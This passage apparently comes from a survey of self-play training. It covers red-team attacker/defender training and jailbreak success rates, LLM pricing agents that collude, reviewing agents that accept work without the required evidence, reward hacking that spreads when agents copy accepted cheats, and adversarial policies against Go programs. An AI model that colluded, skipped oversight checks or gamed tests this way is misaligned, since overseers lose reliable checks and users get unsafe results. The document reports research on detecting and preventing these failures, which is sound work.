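A weak attacker isn't strictly collusion, because players in a zero-sum game can't raise their joint reward. But Self-RedTeam also has some rewards outside its zero-sum core that both roles can earn. Whether the attacker is weak or colluding, the defender would look safe to the designer because nobody is attacking it well.

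#### Separate adapters on a frozen base

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each role. Each adapter has about 1% to 3% as many parameters as the model. The rewards are the same as in Self-RedTeam, but an update to one role can no longer change the other's weights. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the untrained model, Self-RedTeam and the version with separate adapters.

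| Qwen2.5 model | Disguised harmful requests (untrained / Self-RedTeam / adapters) | Shared jailbreaks (untrained / Self-RedTeam / adapters) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% / 88.5% / 72.1% | 67.7% / 60.3% / 32.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 89.7% / 72.6% / 75.6% | 61.3% / 42.3% / 38.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 84.5% / 66.1% / 70.6% | 64.7% / 46.7% / 44.6% |

The adapters made the smallest model much safer. On the two larger models, the adapters did slightly better against shared jailbreaks and slightly worse against disguised requests.

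There is better evidence that separate adapters produce stronger attackers. La Malfa and colleagues gave the attackers 100 harmful requests to disguise and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the target gave real help. Against the same untrained model, the 3-billion-parameter attacker from Self-RedTeam succeeded 18% of the time, and the one with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter attackers, the rates were 9% and 24%.

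In cross-play, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. Attackers with their own adapters succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% and 18% of the time at the two model sizes, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded only 6% of the time at both. This gap could come from stronger attackers, stronger defenders or both, so the test against a common target is a better measure of the attackers' strength.

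Neither test isolates the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam trains the whole network, whereas the adapters leave most of it unchanged. Training one adapter for both roles would separate the effect of sharing weights from that of using adapters. The new attackers also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest model, up from 59. La Malfa and colleagues think length and varied wording explain much of the attackers' success. Training with adapters was also sometimes unstable, and some runs ended with the model producing strings of exclamation marks.

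### Prices that rise without messages

Pricing provides the clearest evidence of collusion through repeated dealings. Each of two sellers can gain today by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not send messages and had no instructions to cooperate. Each kept a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit from charging price *a* after last round's prices *s*, and corrected it every round:

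$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\text{profit}+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here α is the speed of learning and *s*′ is the new pair of prices. The term with δ adds the estimated value of future profits, so a price cut that starts a price war can get a low estimate even if it is profitable today.

By the end of training, the sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. Each had also learned to punish the other's price cuts by cutting its own price, after which both gradually returned to the old prices. This punishment is milder than permanent honest review, but it serves the same purpose.

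The sellers colluded less when they gave less weight (δ) to future profits. With δ = 0.95, as in the main setting, they earned over 80% of the extra profit, but with δ = 0.35 they earned only 16%. Some of that 16% may come from the sellers having only 15 prices to choose from, since rounding up from the competitive price would give about 12%. Sellers with no memory of past prices also gained little. These results suggest that punishment, rather than a failure to learn, sustained the high prices. But in a typical setting, the sellers needed about 850,000 rounds before their behaviour settled.

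#### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds, without any change to their weights. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a machine. Both agents ended up charging more than the competitive price. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more units, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

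Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' stated concerns about price wars affected their prices. They returned to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and continued from there. Prices rose substantially. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Copies of a model may be particularly good at colluding. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how alike the sellers were. The study used an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and made it patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it was told to maximise profit.

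| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one learning program like Calvano's | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

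Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Just giving one player a bigger network may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion in self-play.

Learning from reward doesn't always lead to high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. They tested seven standard learning algorithms in every pairing. One algorithm kept prices near the maximum when it played itself, but 20 of the 21 pairings without it ended at competitive prices. The algorithms that became competitive included PPO, which developers also use to train language models.

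Whether language models in the same market kept prices high depended on how the researchers used them. Agents that read both sellers' recent prices, round by round, and set one price per round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. Seeing exactly how the other seller responds probably makes it easier to establish and maintain a convention of high prices.

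Of these cases, only those with conventional learning programs involved training. The language models had fixed weights and adapted through the text in their prompts. The cases with language models show that a chatbot can begin self-play with a tendency to collude, but not whether training would strengthen that tendency.

### Agents that stop checking each other

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of mutual review that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed. Over ten episodes, two agents each complete a task with software tools and then judge whether the other's answer is correct. They may accept an answer only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000 in total, so an agent that follows the rule must reject every answer.

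Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. The answers are correct about 87% of the time, so accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Breaking the rule therefore earns more points in a single round, unlike in the example of honest review. Because the agents share a payoff, they don't need the threat of punishment to collude. Repetition matters because it gives them time to learn which choice earns more.

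Nobody trained the agents to collude. In the first episode, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model never accepted without the log. After learning that its rejections had been marked wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and soon began accepting. Over ten episodes, both agents accepted without the log 65% of the time. Among the ten models that Shi and colleagues had tested, the rate on the same tasks ranged from 14% to 85%.

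A penalty for accepting wrong work is a poor remedy. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, wrongly rejecting costs 1, and wrongly accepting costs 1 + λ. If a share *p* of the work is correct, rejecting without evidence is better only when

$$\lambda>\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87, and 36 at *p* = 0.95. Skipping the check becomes more tempting as the agents become more competent.

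#### Training agents to require the evidence

Luo and colleagues instead rewarded each verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the complete log had arrived, a right verdict earned +1 and a wrong one earned −1. If it hadn't, rejecting the work earned 0 and accepting it earned −1, even if the work was correct. A program checked whether the log had arrived. During training, the agents still saw the old points, which encouraged them to break the rule, but the new reward determined their weight updates.

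After training on 192 interactions of six episodes each, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of episodes, even when interactions ran for the original ten episodes. They completed their own tasks about as often as before (86.5%, compared with 87.0%). When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. The improvement therefore didn't depend on both agents having learned the same convention.

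The two trained agents shared weights, so sharing weights doesn't make collusion inevitable, but it did cause some interference. When Luo and colleagues trained only the reviewing, without the reward for solving tasks, task success after four updates was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Giving each role its own reward solved the interference without separate networks.

The method worked less completely when the agents could send the whole log. Reviewers still accepted without the log in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%, although in some of these cases they had received a nearly complete log or one in a different format. The experiment also covered only one kind of rule, which a program could check, so it doesn't show how to train reviewers when the evidence is hard to judge.

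Outside such games, agents have also worked together against a check. Luo and colleagues recount that during a company's security test in 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and broke into another company's systems.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy an exploit from one another even when they have no common payoff. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass it. The agents' instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete properly and not to write code to suit particular tests.

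When agents worked alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' programs. A simple check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These agents all used the same OpenAI model, with fixed weights, so the change came entirely from what they read.

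Agents cheated less when a cheat was marked as rejected, but leaving it on display still showed them how to do it. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat, and 68% did when an added line explained that an audit had reversed the decision. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by placing one agent that always cheated in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat.

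Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but the other tested models all cheated more after seeing one.

This is imitation more than collusion, because an agent earns nothing when its neighbour's cheat succeeds. In self-play, the copied behaviour could become permanent, because methods that train a model to imitate its successful conversations would also train it on any cheat the check had accepted. Vaid didn't train any models and leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data would have lasting effects. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those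 that hadn't. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

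## Does skill gained in self-play hold up with outsiders?

During self-play, a chatbot practises only with the other players in its training run. After release, it meets opponents who look for its weaknesses, partners with different habits, and ordinary users. The best evidence about opponents and partners comes from games. Self-play has produced superhuman game-playing programs that a much weaker opponent can beat, and others that cooperate well only with copies of themselves.

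### The weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a publicly available Go program that learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, the adversary, trained solely to beat it.

The adversary started with random weights, played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. It would have learned little from losing every game, so training began with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to ones that searched more positions before each move.

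The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. It won 72% when KataGo had ten million steps. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

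This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to amateurs. It never learned to play Go well, and its strategy works only on an opponent that misjudges rings of stones. Amateurs don't make that mistake, but KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the adversary captured its stones. Wang and colleagues point out that these results are hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture, in which the strongest players should rarely lose to weak ones.

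People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Without any training against them, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win none.

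### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training against the improved program, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 steps of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The researchers then trained adversaries against each defended program.

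| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
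| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. This weakness doesn't involve rings, so the developer's practice positions couldn't have covered it.

The nine-round defence most closely resembles attacker-defender self-play. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries, but the separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the program's compute. The defence did make attacks harder, since this adversary won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 steps. More search also helped the December 2023 program against the new ring attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 steps.

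Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that the defence doesn't work against the next variation of the attack. They suggest training against many more attacks or using a population of opponents, as in policy-space response oracles. They didn't test whether a population would have removed the weakness.

### How far the Go results apply to chatbots

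Some of this clearly applies to chatbots. One that beats strong opponents and survives known attacks can still be easy to exploit with new ones. For example, Self-RedTeam's training helped a lot against a fixed set of disguised requests, but only a little against a live attack spread over several turns.

It is less clear that self-play caused KataGo's weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely cause, mainly because changing the network didn't help. But language models and image classifiers that never trained by self-play can also fail badly when someone searches for their weaknesses. Chatbots may have fewer blind spots of this kind because they learn from text by millions of people before self-play, whereas KataGo learned mostly from games against itself.

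Go is also easier to defend than a chatbot in some respects. It has a limited number of legal moves, and a program never has to play worse to resist an attack. A chatbot has to handle any text, and it can become safer by refusing useful requests. But a company can limit how often an attacker queries its chatbot, add filters, and update the model after an attack. The KataGo adversary faced a frozen target and could query the target's network freely.

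Self-play also produced a strong but easily exploited player of Diplomacy, a board game about the conquest of Europe. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an agent called DORA learned a two-player version entirely through self-play. It took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games. The minimax theorem guarantees that a safe policy exists for this game, but DORA hadn't learned one.

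Self-play can make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, newly trained opponents earned about one point per round against an early version of Solly and less against later ones.

Language models have a more basic weakness in games that require unpredictable choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six current models on matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The prizes were unequal, so the right mixture of heads and tails wasn't always 50/50. An opponent fitted to half of a model's choices, then tested on the rest, earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the gain fell to roughly zero to 14%. These were ordinary models, so the result doesn't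 measure the effect of self-play, but it suggests that a chatbot may need an outside source of randomness to play a mixed equilibrium, such as the 50/50 one in the filter game.

### Partners who don't know the convention

When the outsider is a partner, the danger is misunderstanding. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth, and if they pull different levers, they earn nothing.

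Two copies trained together settle on one of the nine 1-point levers and earn 1 point every time. If each copy then plays with a stranger trained separately, the two players pick the same lever about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Copies trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, because they can earn more by agreeing on a 1-point lever.

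Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds such choices by relabelling one player's game at random during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)\Big]$$

Here *J* is the joint score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. A convention that depends on a particular label fails under most relabellings, so training favours conventions that don't depend on labels.

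They tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. The colours are interchangeable, so φ shuffles them. The table shows each agent's score when paired with its training partner and its average score when paired with agents from other runs.

| Training | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
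|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the training partner barely differ, so they would not have revealed the failure with strangers. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, probably helped because it tied the agents' decisions to facts about the cards.

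Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play with the best Other-Play agent and with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent still did much worse with people than with other agents.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a later method that trains agents to start without any conventions. In three-player Hanabi, its basic version scored 20.5 with its own copies and 20.4 with agents from other training runs, compared with 24.0 and 17.4 for Other-Play. It scored lower than Other-Play with familiar partners, but lost almost nothing when the partners were unfamiliar.

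Other-Play is hard to apply to conversation because the designer has to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In a private code, almost any word could be swapped for any other. But a chatbot that has to talk to people shouldn't treat words as interchangeable, because their ordinary meanings are the convention it needs to follow.

### Diplomacy and human habits

The full version of Diplomacy has seven players. In the "no-press" form that researchers use, they can't talk, but they still need to cooperate. An attack often works only if another player orders a unit to support that exact move. Scores in each game add up to 100%, so seven equal players average 14.3%.

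DORA also learned this version without human data. One DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within a set of habits very different from people's. Even a second DORA from another training run scored only 3.2% among six copies of the first, and one copy of the first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second.

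*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent that stays close to human play. Its planning uses a KL penalty:

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here *u_i* is the player's expected score, π_−i stands for the other players' policies, and τ_i is a policy that imitates people. Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and its only alternative 10% of the time, but the alternative has an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the best policy under this penalty still chooses the familiar move about 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses that move 6% of the time.

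Diplodocus uses a range of λ values to predict the other players' moves, which allows for some who play much as people do and others who are more calculating. It chooses its own move with a low λ, so it can play a strong move that people rarely choose while still predicting that the others will behave more like people.

The next table shows average scores in a mixed population of AI agents and in a tournament with people. Each of the 200 tournament games had one AI agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

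| Agent | Use of human games | With AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of candidate moves in training | 20% | not tested |
| BRBot | Trained against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker anchor throughout | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger anchor throughout | 28% | 27% |

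The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. There is stronger evidence that it is better than DORA, which scored close to average but ranked only 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games.

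Starting from human play wasn't enough by itself. DNVI began by imitating people, but it drifted away from human moves during self-play and did only slightly better than DORA. This result is relevant to chatbots because they also start from human data.

Chatbot self-play has produced a milder version of the same problem. In the cooperative negotiation game, self-play helped GPT-3.5 reach more deals with people, but the improvement was much larger when it played with a copy of itself.

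### Simulated users and real people

A chatbot can also seem better than it is because its simulated users are too easy to serve. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this by comparing 451 recruited people with 31 language models as the customers in 165 customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The customer service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

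The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching up to 77.8%. These models were more polite than people, gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of people's messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A real customer might begin by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one might give a full name, email address and order number straight away.

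Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success rate below its rate with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role. They also told a general-purpose model about the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

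Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success with simulated users can overstate or understate success with people. On the 18 τ-bench tasks they chose, GPT-4o had succeeded in half its conversations with simulated users, and it succeeded in 45.2% of those with participants in the United States. The differences were larger within groups of tasks. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated conversations, it succeeded in 39% with people. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded in 31% with people. Some of that second difference may be chance, because the researchers picked those tasks on the basis that GPT-4o had failed them five times in a row.

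The simulated users also represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a separate test on 115 tasks, changing only the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

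An earlier study supports this. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study of online shopping by Lu and colleagues, in which simulated users' actions differed substantially from those of real shoppers. Another 2025 study, by Dou and colleagues, is more encouraging. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that simulated users with detailed profiles agreed better with human ratings.

None of these comparisons measured the effect of training a chatbot with the simulated users. Such training could widen the gap, since it would reward the chatbot for relying on customers to be clear and patient.

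The reward can be misleading too. Zhou and colleagues compared τ-bench's automatic check, which looks for an exact result in a database, with people's opinions. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People may sometimes have been wrong, since customers can't see the database, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. But the disagreement is large enough that a chatbot trained with this check as its reward might not learn what its users want.

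### How to test a claim about self-play

Five tests would expose most of these problems. Each can also miss something, so a convincing evaluation needs several.

| Test | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A measure outside the game | Players get better at beating or helping each other without becoming more capable | Damage to abilities that the measure leaves out |
| Cross-play | A convention that works only within one training run | A convention that all the runs share but people don't |
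| A freshly trained opponent | A weakness that the training opponents never exploited | A weakness that the new opponent doesn't find either |
| A judge not used in training | Tricks that work only on the training judge | Faults that both judges overlook |
| A static opponent with equal compute | Credit to self-play for gains that other training would also bring | Weaknesses that both kinds of training leave |

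An outside measure is necessary because the score within the game can be almost meaningless. A player wins about half its games against an equal copy of itself, however much both improve. The measure should match the claim being made. For example, Bakhtin and colleagues tested how well their agents predicted people's moves in about 630 games left out of training. They found that DNVI and DORA were moving away from human play, which the agents' results against copies of themselves couldn't show.

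**Cross-play** pairs players from separate runs. For two trained pairs, A and B, the score is

$$XP(A,B)=\tfrac12\Big[J(A^1,B^2)+J(B^1,A^2)\Big]$$

where the superscripts are the two roles. A pair's ordinary self-play score minus its cross-play score shows how much it depends on a familiar partner. With opponents, as in La Malfa and colleagues' tests of attackers and defenders, cross-play instead compares the strength of different training methods.

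Separate training runs usually differ only in their random starting point, so the resulting agents might be too similar for a fair test of how they play with outsiders. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this by varying technical details of the training method Other-Play in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. Pairing agents from runs with different starting points was therefore an adequate test in this case, though the study covered only one game and one method.

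Cross-play between AI agents is a poor substitute for testing with people. In Hanabi, the self-play agent averaged 20.99 with other runs of its own method but only 9.15 with human players. Chatbots built from the same base model may share even more habits.

**A freshly trained opponent** should train against the finished, frozen model, with enough compute to be a serious threat. The result also depends on how the opponent is trained. One standard method produced an opponent that beat the two-player DORA 77.0% of the time, while a method adapted from DORA's own training produced one that won 90.5%. Any such result is therefore only a minimum estimate of how exploitable a model is. GPT-5.6's result against GPT-Red doesn't meet this test because GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's prompts.

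Ideally, some of the new judges should be people, because language models can share the same bias. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the customer service agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale. They suggest comparing many systems with simulated users first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking changes, the simulated results aren't a sound basis for choosing between the systems.

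**A static opponent** shows whether it matters that the opponent keeps learning. OpenAI compared defenders trained against different attackers and found that those facing trained attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. To credit self-play with such a gain, a researcher would also need to train a defender against a strong but fixed attacker, using the same total compute. That total has to include the compute used to train the attacker, which can be most of it. In the nine-round Go defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. A stronger opponent isn't always worth the extra compute, as Arcadia's null result with stronger critiques suggests.
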